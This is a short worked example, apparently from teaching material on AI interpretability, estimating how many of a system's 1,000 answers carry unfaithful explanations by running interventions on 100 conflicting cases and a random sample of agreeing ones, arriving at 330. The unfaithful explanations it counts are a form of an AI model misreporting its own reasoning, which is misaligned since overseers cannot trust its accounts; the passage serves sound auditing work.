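Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, and its modules' explanations conflict for 100 of them. An engineer runs interventions on all 100 and on a random sample of 100 from the 900 where the explanations agree. Suppose 60 of the conflicting cases and 30 of the sampled agreeing cases have an unfaithful explanation. Scaling the 30 up to all 900 agreeing cases gives about 270, so the estimate for the whole system is 330 in 1,000. If the engineer had checked only the conflicts, they would have missed the 270, which are most of the total.
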